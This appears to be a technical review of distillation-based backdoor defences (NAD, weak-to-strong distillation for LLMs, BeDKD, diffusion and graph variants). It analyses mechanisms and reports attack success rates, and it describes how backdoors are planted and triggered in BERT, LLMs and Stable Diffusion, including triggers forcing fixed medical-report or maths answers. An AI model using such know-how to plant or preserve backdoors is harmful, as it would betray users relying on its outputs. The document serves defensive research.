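Li and colleagues call their first reason integration. Suppose the trigger adds 0.5 to each of 40 channels at one position. Each addition is small beside a channel that responds to the object with an activation of 3, but their squares add up to 40 × 0.25 = 10, more than that channel's 9.

Summing over channels makes the trigger easier to see, but this doesn't favour attention maps over raw activations as a training target, because the squared distance between two feature maps is also a sum over channels. If the student had these 40 responses and the teacher had none, that distance would also grow by 10. Both losses would therefore reflect the effect on a triggered image, but neither is computed on triggered images during training.

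Li and colleagues also use integration to explain how a fine-tuned teacher can purify its student. Fine-tuning has already suppressed the trigger's effect in the teacher and strengthened its benign responses, and they suggest that this improvement accumulates in the student. However, the attention loss is lowest when the student's maps equal the teacher's, so something else must explain why the student's backdoor ended up weaker than the teacher's.

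Ordinary distillation provides a small test of whether summing matters. Zagoruyko and Komodakis tried a map that keeps only the strongest channel at each position instead of summing the channels. The student's error was 8.08%, about the same as with the summed maps, though these networks had no backdoor.

### A gradient for backdoor neurons

The second claim is that the attention map sends a gradient even to backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate. The full gradient shows how strong this signal can be.

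Let $a$ be the student's attention map at one layer, with the value $A_m = \sum_i F_{i,m}^2$ at position $m$. Let $\hat a$ and $\hat t$ be the student's and teacher's maps after normalisation, and let $c = \hat a \cdot \hat t$ be their cosine similarity. Since both normalised maps have length 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\hat t - \hat a\|_2 = \sqrt{2 - 2c}.$$

The chain rule then gives the gradient in three steps:

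$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial c} = -\frac{1}{\mathcal{L}}, \qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial A_m} = \frac{\hat t_m - c\,\hat a_m}{\|a\|_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial A_m}{\partial F_{i,m}} = 2F_{i,m}.$$

Their product is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial F_{i,m}} = 2F_{i,m}\,\frac{c\,\hat a_m - \hat t_m}{\mathcal{L}\,\|a\|_2}.$$

The fraction is the same for every channel at a given position, so the gradient differs between channels only through the activation $F_{i,m}$, which is zero for a silent neuron.

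In the worked example for NAD, the student's map was (4, 2, 4, 10) and the teacher's was (4, 2, 4, 2). The fraction at position 4 is about 0.041, so the gradient is 0.25 for the channel with an activation of 3 and 0.08 for the channel with an activation of 1. A third channel with an activation of 0.1 would have a gradient of about 0.008.

The loss also doesn't distinguish backdoor channels from benign ones. If training could change the activations directly, one small step would multiply every activation at a given position by the same factor, so a backdoor channel at 0.1 and a benign one at 3 would shrink by the same percentage. Increasing $\beta$ strengthens the signal to both.

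The claim therefore holds only for backdoor neurons that are at least weakly active on clean images. Activations of exactly zero may be uncommon if the attention maps are computed from the sum at the end of a residual block, before a rectifier sets negative values to zero.

Whether this signal weakens the response to the trigger depends on what clean images and the trigger have in common. Let $x$ be the input to a neuron from a patch of a clean image, $v$ its input from a patch with the trigger, and $w$ its weights. If the error signal is $\delta$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one update changes the weights by $-\eta\,\delta\,x$. The response to the trigger then changes by

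$$\Delta(w \cdot v) = -\eta\,\delta\,(x \cdot v).$$

For example, if $x = (1, 0, 2)$ and $v = (1, 3, 0)$, then $x \cdot v = 1$ and $x \cdot x = 5$, so the response to the trigger changes by a fifth as much as the response to the clean patch, in the same direction. Training on clean images can alter a backdoor in this way. But the formula applies to every loss, including plain cross-entropy. The response to the trigger also rises if $\delta$ is negative.

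Li and colleagues' comparison of attention operators also tests the gradient explanation, though they did not design it to. With $p = 1$, the map adds up absolute values, so the gradient no longer shrinks with the activation, and a channel at 0.1 gets as strong a signal as one at 3. If this signal were the main reason for NAD's success, $p = 1$ should remove more of the backdoor than $p = 2$. In their four runs on BadNets it removed less, but the two equivalent runs with $p = 1$ differed too much for this to be conclusive.

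### Freedom to change

The third explanation is regularisation. A target with few dimensions leaves the student more freedom. WRN-16-1 has 28,672 activations per image at the ends of its three groups of layers, and NAD reduces them to 1,344 map values. The student can redistribute in any way the strength at each position among the channels without changing the loss.

Raw activations leave no such freedom. With a fine-tuned teacher, matching them would hold the student near its starting point, backdoor included.

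Zagoruyko and Komodakis's results on CIFAR-10 support the point that a stricter target isn't necessarily better. The table gives the student's median test error over five runs, in per cent. NIN is an older convolutional design, and the last column is for ordinary distillation on the outputs.

| Student | Teacher | No teacher | Attention maps | Full activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
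| Thin NIN | Wide NIN | 9.38 | 8.93 | 9.05 | 8.55 |
| WRN-16-1 | WRN-16-2 | 8.77 | 7.93 | 8.51 | 7.41 |
| WRN-16-1 | WRN-40-1 | 8.77 | 8.25 | 8.62 | 8.39 |
| WRN-16-2 | WRN-40-2 | 6.31 | 5.85 | 6.24 | 6.08 |

On average, matching full activations lowered the error by 0.20 points, matching attention maps by 0.57 and matching outputs by 0.70. The outputs are also a loose target, with only ten numbers per image, so attention maps have no special advantage over them here.

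Some of the benefit may not require a teacher. In another experiment, Zagoruyko and Komodakis trained a small network to give the same input gradients for an image and its mirror image. This lowered the error from 13.5% to 11.8%, slightly more than ordinary distillation (12.1%). Matching the attention maps of a modified teacher gave 11.2%. These were single runs, but they suggest that a constraint can improve a network without passing on knowledge from a teacher.

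The student's greater freedom explains why matching attention maps might work better than matching raw activations, but not why it works better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has no matching loss, so it leaves the student the most freedom of the three, including the freedom to keep its backdoor. An explanation of NAD must also identify what pushes the student away from its backdoored starting point.

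### Forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it trains on data that do not require it, could provide that push. Ying and Wu hold that fine-tuning, NAD and ARGD all depend on this effect and do not actively remove the backdoor. (They refer to a fall in clean accuracy but appear to mean the attack success rate.) A large change to the weights may damage both ordinary classification and the response to the trigger, and training on clean images then repairs only the classification.

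Ying and Wu don't test this directly, for example by measuring how far the weights move, but several earlier results fit it. The two NAD runs with squared activations lost the most accuracy in the first epoch and ended with the lowest ASRs. Larger values of $\beta$ removed more of the backdoor and did more damage. Teachers with just over 60% accuracy worked well on BadNets. Pang and colleagues' repair, which replaces a fifth of the weights with random numbers, worked almost as well when the student learned only from hard labels.

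Forgetting can also explain how the student surpasses its teacher. Both are fine-tuned, but the attention loss adds a further disturbance to the student's training.

The published loss could cause such a disturbance even if the two networks' maps were already similar. The length of its gradient with respect to the student's map is

$$\left\| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} \right\|_2 = \frac{1}{\|a\|_2}\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}},$$

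which approaches $1/\|a\|_2$ as the maps become alike. The push therefore doesn't fade as the student gets closer to the teacher, and $\beta$ multiplies it by a large number. This depends on the implementation. If the code squares the difference between the maps, the gradient shrinks towards zero as they converge.

Two results are hard to explain by forgetting alone. First, in both runs with squared activations, the ASR rose again in the second epoch, although the student was training only on clean images. Clean images could hardly have taught it the trigger again, so part of the backdoor must have survived the first epoch. Second, fine-tuning in Li and colleagues' experiments also began at a high learning rate but left most of the clean-label backdoor in place, so a high learning rate is evidently not always enough. Fine-tuning may have moved the weights less than NAD did, or moved them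 in directions that mattered less to the trigger.

Forgetting and freedom to change explain the results best when combined. The attention loss may disturb the network strongly, while its loose target lets the network settle into a different solution. A loss on raw activations would prevent that change. This combined explanation accounts for more of the results than integration or the gradient claim does, but no experiment has tested it directly.

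### Maps that move off the trigger

The most striking evidence for NAD comes from Li and colleagues' plots for triggered images, in which the activation in the last group of layers moved off the trigger after repair. For the clean-label attack, NAD also left stronger activation outside the trigger than mode connectivity repair did.

These pictures show that the repair changed how the network processes those images, but not that matching the attention maps weakened the backdoor. Mode connectivity repair also shifted the maps away from the trigger, though it has no attention loss. Any repair that weakens the trigger's effect on the activations will change the maps, because they are calculated from those activations.

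An attention map can also look clean when the backdoor still works on other images. In the BadNets picture, fine-tuning left almost no activation in the trigger's corner, yet the attack still succeeded on about one image in six. Each picture shows the map for a single image, and the repair may have succeeded on that image.

The test with the trigger in the centre of the image is more informative because a network that attends to the object usually attends to that position too. If NAD worked mainly by directing attention to the right part of the image, it should have been less effective in this test than with the trigger in the corner, but it was about equally effective.

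### Attention as a carrier of useful knowledge

The idea that attention contains useful knowledge has stronger support outside security. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) is by a different group from NAD's and studies the attention weights of transformers, whereas NAD matches activation maps.

The teacher was a large vision transformer that had learned to reconstruct images with missing patches. The student started with random weights and learned to classify ImageNet photographs, either using the teacher's attention weights directly or learning to produce similar ones. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

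| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From scratch, no teacher | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning all the teacher's weights | 85.7 |
| Using the teacher's attention weights | 85.1 |
| Learning to match the teacher's attention weights | 85.7 |
| Using an untrained teacher's attention weights | 72.7 |
| Learning to match an untrained teacher's attention weights | 76.3 |

The attention weights alone were enough to match fine-tuning. The control with an untrained teacher shows that the student benefited from what the teacher had learned, not just from having a target. The student's internal features were about as different from the fine-tuned network's as those of a network trained from scratch. So a student can learn useful attention from a teacher without copying its features, which is what a defender would want if the teacher still has part of a backdoor.

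The student that matched attention was as accurate as the fine-tuned network on ImageNet, but 0.5 to 2.8 points less accurate on four sets of unusual photographs, drawings and new test images. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, tested 20 teachers from 11 families and found that students of four families did worse than students trained from scratch, by as much as 5.1 points. These students could not use the attention they had copied because they lacked components of their teachers' architecture. Adding those components, with random weights, reversed the failure for all four families. The quality of the teachers' attention maps, judged by how well they located objects, did not predict which transfers would fail.

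*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) tested whether copying attention also makes a student robust to unusual images, using a small transformer and 100 ImageNet classes. On held-out images, the student's attention was 97 times closer to the teacher's than the attention of a network fine-tuned from the teacher's weights. Ponnock also tracked one feature of the student's attention during training, how similar it was across patches. This similarity settled by epoch 24, but robustness kept improving almost until epoch 300. With full training, most of the difference in robustness between the student and the fine-tuned network disappeared, while the attention stayed the same.

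Ponnock then deliberately changed the attention by adding a penalty that made patches differ more in which parts of the image they attended to. The increase was about half the original difference between the student and the fine-tuned network. It had no detectable effect on robustness, though with three runs per setting the experiment could have missed an effect of a few points. Still, unlike the visual evidence for NAD, the experiment changed attention and then measured behaviour.

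In repair, the student starts as a trained network and has labelled images to train on, so it already has most of the benign behaviour that attention might supply. These studies make it plausible that matching attention helps preserve or restore that behaviour. They don't explain how a student would lose a backdoor, because their students began without one.

### Abnormal attention in backdoored language models

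Attention can also be part of how a backdoor works. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examined versions of BERT that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. In some heads, most words give their largest weight to the same word, which might be "brilliant" in a clean review. When Lyu and colleagues added the trigger word "entirely", the same head in a backdoored model focused on the trigger instead.

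This drift was common in backdoored models and much rarer in clean ones. On film reviews from IMDB, 79% of backdoored models had at least one head that drifted from a word expressing an opinion to the trigger, compared with 10% of clean models. For heads that normally focus on punctuation or special separator symbols, the shares were 86% and 1%. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) likewise found heads dominated by the trigger in 90 of 95 backdoored models and in none of 94 clean ones. (The percentage it gives, 93.68%, corresponds to 89 models.)

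Lyu and colleagues also calculated how much each attention weight contributed to the model's answer, and found that the weights involving the trigger contributed most. They then used pruning to test whether the drift causes the wrong answers, and concluded that it is the main cause. This test is better evidence of a causal role than a picture of attention alone.

These findings support attention as a target for repair, but they also show why clean inputs may not be enough. The heads that later drift behave normally on clean reviews, so a loss that compares attention only on those reviews would do little to correct them.

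### Clean images leave triggered images unconstrained

The main objection to any explanation of NAD based on what attention maps contain is that the loss never compares the maps of triggered images. Suppose the teacher is a clean network and the student is a copy of it with one added channel, which responds only to the checkerboard trigger and raises the score for "airplane". The attention loss is already zero, but the backdoor works on every triggered image.

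Only weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, would change this channel. With Li and colleagues' settings, it would reduce the weights by about 1% over the whole repair.

Real backdoors are probably less separate from ordinary features than this channel, and NAD does work against many of them. The example shows that this success must come from the changes training makes while reaching the match, and from the features that clean images share with the trigger, rather than from the match itself. In *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) matched a model's attention on clean inputs to a benign teacher's, and the backdoor remained.

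### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A researcher could test whether forgetting explains the backdoor's removal by giving the student mismatched attention maps. For each clean image, the teacher would supply its map of a different image. The researcher would raise $\beta$ until the student's weights had moved as far as they do in ordinary NAD, then turn off the attention loss and let accuracy recover. A second student, trained with ordinary NAD, would get the same recovery period. If both students ended with the same ASR and accuracy, the content of the maps would matter little. To test whether a teacher is necessary at all, the researcher could make equally large random changes to a third student's weights and then fine-tune it.

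To test the effect of the freedom that attention matching leaves to individual channels, a researcher could divide the 64 channels of the last group into sets and match one attention map per set. One set gives ordinary NAD, while 64 sets would match the squared activation of every channel separately. Using more sets would therefore tighten the constraint gradually without changing the form of the loss.

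This experiment should use two teachers. The first would be the usual fine-tuned copy. The second would be a clean network that the researcher trains and then copies, planting the backdoor only in the copy, so that the channels of the two networks still largely correspond. If strict matching preserves a backdoor because it ties the student to a teacher close to the backdoored network, more sets should raise the ASR with the fine-tuned teacher but not with the clean one. If the effect comes from adding up channels instead, more sets should raise the ASR with both.

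To test the gradient claim, a researcher who planted the backdoor could identify the channels that respond most to the trigger and block the attention loss's gradient to them during NAD. These channels would still count towards the attention map, and the classification loss would train them as usual. If the ASR fell as far as in ordinary NAD, the drop would not require the attention loss to train those channels directly. In a separate run, the researcher should block the gradient to the same number of other channels with similar activations on clean images, to check that the result doesn't come from weakening the attention loss in general.

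A researcher could check the visual evidence by running the same triggered image through both networks and replacing the purified network's activations at the trigger's position with those from the backdoored network. If this restored the attacker's answer, the later layers would still respond to the trigger's signal, and the repair would have acted mainly on the earlier layers that produce it. If the answer stayed correct, the later layers would have changed as well, which an attention map at that position could not show.

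## Transformers, language models, image generators and graph networks

Li and colleagues calculated NAD's attention maps from the three groups of layers in a small convolutional network. A transformer has its own attention weights and is often so large that retraining it takes a lot of compute. To repair one by distillation, a defender has to decide what the student should match, which of its layers correspond to the teacher's, and where to get a clean teacher.

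### What a student could match

Each layer of a transformer produces one vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token (a word, part of a word or image patch). An attention head converts each token's hidden state into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Its output for token $m$ is

$$o_m = \sum_n a_{mn} v_n, \qquad a_{mn} = \operatorname{softmax}_n\!\big(q_m \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d}\big),$$

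where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The attention weights $a_{mn}$ determine how much each token contributes to the output, and the values determine what it contributes.

Lyu and colleagues found that the trigger draws the attention of some heads in backdoored BERT models, so attention weights seem a natural target for distillation. However, matching the weights does not constrain the values they multiply. Suppose that, in both teacher and student, a head gives a weight of 0.9 to an ordinary word with the value 1 and a weight of 0.1 to the trigger. If the trigger's value is 0 in the teacher and 20 in the student, the head's output is 0.9 in the teacher and 2.9 in the student.

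Hidden states include the effect of the values. For a 50-token sentence, one layer of the standard BERT model has 50 × 768 = 38,400 activations in its hidden states and 12 × 50 × 50 = 30,000 attention weights. A NAD-style attention map would sum the squared activations for each token, giving only 50 numbers.

Pairing layers is difficult when the two networks differ in size. BERT has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096. The two models also split text into tokens differently, so their tokens don't line up. Matching only the final layer or the outputs avoids most of these problems.

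NAD fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model to serve as the teacher, which takes a lot of compute when the model is large. A defender can instead train a much smaller clean model as the teacher, or use the suspect model's own answers to inputs without the trigger.

### NAD on vision transformers and a vision-language model

*Not All Prompts Are Secure (2024)* tested NAD on vision transformers that users adapt with prompts, which are learned vectors that the model processes together with the image patches while its original weights stay fixed. After NAD with 1,000 clean images, the paper's own attack still had an ASR above 96% in every case, although other attacks had lower ASRs.

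This is a weak test of attention matching. It used only the input embedding layer, which converts each patch into a vector before information from other patches can affect it. The repair could change only the prompts, which don't affect the patch vectors at that layer. The result doesn't show what would happen if the student matched deeper layers and could change all its weights.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, tested NAD on a model that describes images. Their attack pastes a small picture into the corner of each poisoned training image and replaces the caption with a description of the small picture. The model learns to describe whatever appears in that corner, so the attacker can choose new messages after training. Applying NAD to the part of the model that processes images reduced the ASR only from 92.00% to 89.33% and lowered the model's score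 on GQA, a set of questions about images, from 60.45 to 57.17.

In Lin and colleagues' main set-up, however, the image-processing part stays frozen while the model learns the backdoor, so NAD may have had nothing to remove there. The attack also relies on the model's normal ability to recognise pictures, which a repair should preserve. A better test would apply distillation to the language part, which learned to give the corner priority.

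### A small teacher for a large language model

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a teacher about 70 times smaller than the student. The defender downloads BERT, which has 110 million parameters, from its official source and trains all its parameters on clean examples of the task. This teacher then guides the student, a backdoored model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

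To save compute, the student trains with LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two smaller matrices to it. LoRA often trains only a tiny share of the parameters, but Zhao and colleagues use an unusually large rank of 512. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the two smaller matrices together have about 4.2 million entries (2 × 4,096 × 512), a quarter as many as the original.

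The student's loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + \gamma\,\big\| h_S - h_T \big\|_2^2 .$$

The student's loss combines cross-entropy on the true labels, the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's outputs at a temperature of 2, and the squared distance between their final hidden states, $h_T$ and $h_S$. An extra linear layer in the teacher makes its final hidden state as wide as the student's. This layer trains with the teacher and then stays fixed, whereas the regressor in FitNets trains with the student.

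Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 on two sentiment tasks, SST-2 (film reviews) and CR (product reviews), and on sorting AG's News articles into four topics. They planted each backdoor with 1,000 poisoned examples. The triggers were the rare characters "mn", a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, and a particular sentence structure. They repaired the models using 8,000 news articles and apparently the full training sets of the two smaller tasks.

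The table gives averages over the three models, in per cent. The baseline is LoRA training on the same clean data without a teacher.

| Task | Trigger | ASR, LoRA only | ASR with teacher | Accuracy, LoRA only | Accuracy with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Characters | 97.47 | 5.17 | 95.96 | 96.17 |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 91.05 | 10.23 | 96.10 | 95.57 |
| SST-2 | Structure | 19.76 | 15.69 | 96.12 | 95.75 |
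| CR | Characters | 95.36 | 5.82 | 93.80 | 93.16 |
| CR | Sentence | 94.04 | 11.16 | 93.12 | 91.57 |
| CR | Structure | 20.28 | 13.54 | 90.36 | 90.97 |
| AG's News | Characters | 93.38 | 7.73 | 92.83 | 91.87 |
| AG's News | Sentence | 93.91 | 16.62 | 93.17 | 91.30 |
| AG's News | Structure | 89.20 | 33.60 | 92.37 | 92.17 |

The teacher greatly reduced the ASR wherever the backdoor had survived LoRA training, and accuracy fell by less than two points. On the two-class tasks, a model with 96% accuracy would have an ASR of about 4% from ordinary errors alone if they were spread evenly across the classes. Rewriting a sentence to fit the structural trigger can also obscure its meaning, which may explain why the ASR on the sentiment tasks stayed near 15%. For Vicuna on AG's News, the structural trigger still had an ASR of 46.80%.

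However, LoRA training is a weak baseline. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights without a teacher, the ASR of the character trigger on SST-2 fell to 7.37% for Llama 3 and 17.38% for Vicuna, but stayed at 80.74% for Qwen2.5. With the small teacher and LoRA, the ASR was 2.20% for Llama 3, 6.27% for Vicuna and 7.04% for Qwen2.5. The teacher's advantage over full fine-tuning therefore ranged from about 5 points for Llama 3 to 74 for Qwen2.5.

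The method also worked with other teachers and ways of training. With GPT-2 as the teacher, the ASR on the same task was between 0% and 4.62%. With prompt tuning, the ASR was 20.35%, 11.77% and 8.91%. Prompt tuning trains a few input vectors and leaves the language model's backdoored weights unchanged, so the lower ASR depended on those vectors. Zhao and colleagues also report an ASR below 10% for four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. But the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model are identical to those for Llama 3 in their main results, so that row may be a copying error.

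### Why the feature loss worked here

Zhao and colleagues removed the teacher's two losses in turn, using the sentence trigger on SST-2. The first three numeric columns give the ASR in per cent.

| Losses | Llama 3 | Vicuna | Qwen2.5 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 99.89 | 90.21 | 83.06 | 96.10 |
| Labels and outputs | 84.27 | 91.20 | 68.54 | 96.14 |
| Labels and hidden states | 5.39 | 5.83 | 32.56 | 94.69 |
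| All three | 9.13 | 10.89 | 10.89 | 95.17 |

Matching hidden states removed most of the backdoor, while matching outputs removed little. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that matching raw activations left the backdoor almost intact.

The choice of teacher probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues' teacher was a fine-tuned copy of the student, whereas BERT learned its features separately. The extra linear layer then arranges those features in a way unrelated to the student's. The student has to reorganise its final hidden states to match them, which may break the link between the trigger and the target class. The comparison supports the idea that a strict loss preserves a backdoor only when the teacher is close to the backdoored network, but the two experiments also differ in architecture, task and layer.

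Output matching may have had a weak effect partly because its loss is small. A divergence between two sets of class probabilities is usually much smaller than a squared distance between thousands of activations, but Zhao and colleagues used weights of 0.001 or 0.2 for both losses, depending on the task and model. A larger weight on the output loss might have removed more of the backdoor. They found that the defence was less sensitive to the weight of the output loss than to that of the feature loss.

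Most of the tests involve classification, but two involve generated answers. In one, Qwen2.5 summarised radiology reports, and the trigger made it write "no special concern needed". The ASR was 95.62% after LoRA training and 0.19% with a teacher. In the other, the trigger made the model answer 0 to maths problems, and the repair left an ASR of about 3%. The teacher for the generation task was a smaller model with the same architecture as the student. Each backdoor produces one fixed answer, so these tests don't show whether the method would remove a backdoor that makes a model write harmful text or insecure code in many forms.

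### Using poisoned examples to erase the backdoor

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) object in *BeDKD* that this approach needs too much clean data. Their method uses 320 clean examples per class and 32 poisoned ones, which the defender finds automatically in the training set. It therefore suits someone who trained a model on untrusted data, but not someone who downloaded only the finished model.

To find poisoned examples, the defender makes a copy of the backdoored model and trains it on clean sentences with deliberately wrong labels. This disrupts its ordinary classification. A second loss keeps its outputs and final hidden states close to the original model's, to limit the damage to the backdoor. The defender then runs the suspect training data through both models and calculates the average difference between their class probabilities:

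$$\text{difference}(x) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} \big| p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{copy}}(y \mid x) \big|,$$

where $Y$ is the set of classes. If the original gives a clean review probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the disrupted copy gives 0.20 and 0.80, the difference is 0.75. For a triggered review, the probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.01 in the original and 0.96 and 0.04 in the copy, a difference of only 0.03. The method marks an example as poisoned if the difference is below 0.1.

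The repair starts with another copy of the backdoored model as the student and keeps the original as the teacher. It alternates between two kinds of training:

- On clean examples, the student learns the true labels and matches the teacher's outputs and final hidden states.
- On the poisoned examples, the same loss has a minus sign, which pushes the student away from the attacker's label and from the teacher's response.

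Wu and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers for SST-2, offensive language (OLID) and AG's News. They used six attacks, with triggers ranging from rare words to a particular writing style. They also tested Zhao and colleagues' method. The table gives averages over the six attacks, in per cent. The last column shows the ASR that a clean model with the same accuracy as BeDKD would have if its errors were evenly spread.

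| Task | Fine-tuning | Small-teacher method | BeDKD | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after BeDKD | ASR from ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 66.53 | 27.25 | 1.79 | 89.98 | 90.52 | 9.5 |
| OLID | 84.41 | 17.61 | 1.27 | 80.19 | 82.07 | 17.9 |
| AG's News | 60.47 | 3.34 | 0.81 | 93.57 | 93.63 | 2.1 |

The comparison with Zhao and colleagues' method differs somewhat from their own experiments, where the teacher was much smaller than the student. Here the student is BERT, so the teacher is probably not much smaller. BeDKD also has the considerable advantage of poisoned examples to learn from.

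On SST-2 and OLID, BeDKD's ASR is well below the level that ordinary errors would produce. On OLID, the rare-word trigger never produced the attacker's answer, although the model misclassified about 19% of ordinary texts. The trigger probably still affects the model but now pushes it away from the target class, which would be a natural result of the loss with the minus sign. This push could also make the model misclassify triggered texts that belong to the target class. The ASR leaves these texts out, so a defender should also measure accuracy on them.

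In the ablation on SST-2, adding the method that finds poisoned examples made the average ASR much lower. It fell from 92.91% to 43.28% for ordinary distillation from the backdoored teacher into a copy of itself, and from 66.53% to 24.36% for fine-tuning. The full alternating method reduced it to 1.79%.

Wu and colleagues tested the hidden-state loss and output matching together in the copy that finds poisoned examples. Without these two losses, the copy missed 62% of poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 14% of clean ones. With them, it missed 21% and wrongly flagged 1.3%. At those rates, about one in eight flagged examples would be clean if a tenth of the training data were poisoned, and most would be clean if only 1% were. Wu and colleagues didn't test the hidden-state loss separately in the repair. The repair still worked at 5% poisoning, the lowest rate in their tests.

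More clean data did not consistently help. With 80 clean examples per class, the ASR was below 2% for every attack, but accuracy averaged only 87.6%. With 640 per class and still only 32 poisoned examples, accuracy was higher, but the ASR of the writing-style trigger rose to 10.09%. Wu and colleagues suggest that too many clean examples weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. These results are all for classification, so they don't show how the method would work on a model that generates text.

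### Cross-attention in an image generator

When the defender knows the trigger, a backdoored model can be its own teacher. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to Stable Diffusion v1-4, a model with about a billion parameters that generates images from written prompts. The model starts with random noise and removes it in many steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the image, using cross-attention to connect positions in the image to words in the prompt.

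The teacher gets a clean prompt, such as "a majestic castle on a hill", and the student gets the same prompt with the trigger added. The loss compares the noise that the two predict and their cross-attention weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{noise}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}.$$

Both terms are mean squared differences.

The trigger words don't appear in the teacher's prompt, so the teacher has no attention weights for them. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes: random noise, which scatters the attention; a black image, which reduces it towards zero; and the teacher's attention to a random word. They tested two backdoors, one that adds a patch to the corner of the image and one that makes the whole image black and white. People judged the results for 100 triggered prompts. The table gives the percentage of images without the attacker's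 change.

| Method | Patch | Black-and-white style |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct images with triggered prompts | 97 | 81 |
| Noise prediction only | 97 | 90 |
| With attention, random noise as target | 100 | 85 |
| With attention, black image as target | 98 | 93 |
| With attention, random word as target | 45 | 76 |

The abstract's figures of 100% for patches and 93% for styles come from different versions of the method. A defender who had to choose one version would get either 100% for patches and 85% for styles, or 98% and 93%. The black-image version succeeded on only one more image in 100 for the patch, and three more for the style, than matching noise alone. With 100 prompts, a result of 93% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it is uncertain whether cross-attention helps removal. Choosing the wrong target clearly did harm in the random-word results.

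A separate test with 50 prompts varied $\alpha$ for the patch backdoor. The repair removed 97% of patches at $\alpha = 0.3$, 100% at 0.5, 90% at 0.7 and none at 1, where the loss included only attention. Attention matching alone may have failed because it does not constrain the values. Another possible reason is that Stable Diffusion processes prompts from left to right, so information about a trigger at the beginning can reach the image through attention to later words.

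The attention loss may still help preserve the rest of the image. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues found that matching noise alone removed the patch but often noticeably changed the picture, while the attention-guided version stayed closer to the original. On an automatic measure of image quality for the patch backdoor, the black-image version scored 0.707, noise matching alone scored 0.693, and the random-noise version scored 0.689.

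Requiring the defender to know the trigger is demanding, but part of it may be enough. When the full trigger was "New Trigger", a repair that used only "New" removed 99% of patches, and one that used only "Trigger" removed 95%. This doesn't help a defender who has no idea which words to test.

### Attention maps for graphs

A graph network works on data such as molecules, in which nodes represent atoms and edges represent bonds. Each layer updates a node's activations by combining them with those of its neighbours. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* adapts NAD to these networks under the name GraphNAD. The teacher is again a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network, and an attention map has one value per node:

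$$A_v = \frac{D_v}{\max_u D_u}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_{i,v}|^p .$$

Here $D_v$ is the number of edges at node $v$, so nodes with more edges get more weight. In a chain of three atoms, for example, the atoms have 1, 2 and 1 edges. If every atom has a squared activation sum of 4, the map is (2, 4, 2). The attention loss then normalises and compares the maps as in NAD. Some graph networks have learned attention weights, but GraphNAD doesn't use them, so it can also work on networks without them.

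A further loss compares how the activations change between layers. For layers $i$ and $j$, the method computes

$$R^{ij} = \frac{F^i - F^j}{\|F^i - F^j\|_2}$$

in both networks and compares the results with a sliced Wasserstein distance. This distance projects the data onto many directions, sorts the projected values from each network and compares them in order. It is zero for (1, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1), for instance, because the sorted lists are the same. The loss therefore constrains the overall distribution of the changes but not which node each change belongs to.

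The experiments tested three attacks on four datasets, with 3% of the data as the clean set. The table gives averages over the attacks, in per cent.

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 78.18 | 1.48 | 71.61 | 71.13 |
| COLLAB | 83.77 | 0.57 | 79.89 | 75.57 |
| AIDS | 86.12 | 0.62 | 98.44 | 98.45 |
| Fingerprint | 96.93 | 1.77 | 61.00 | 59.40 |

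As with MultiKD and BeDKD, some of these ASRs are lower than a clean network's would be. PROTEINS has two classes, so 71% accuracy with errors spread evenly between them would give an ASR of about 29%.

The amount of training is also surprisingly small. For PROTEINS, 3% of 1,113 graphs is about 33, which fit into a single batch of 64, so thirty epochs would give only 30 updates, at a learning rate of 0.001. So little training seems unlikely to almost eliminate the backdoor, unless the paper leaves out some settings.

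The ablation is more informative than most ablations for image classifiers because it includes a run with neither distillation loss. The paper doesn't name the dataset, but the accuracies suggest it is AIDS.

| Losses added to the classification loss | ASR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.66 | 91.18 |
| Relations between layers | 10.31 | 90.00 |
| Attention maps | 3.61 | 89.71 |
| Both | 0.62 | 97.50 |

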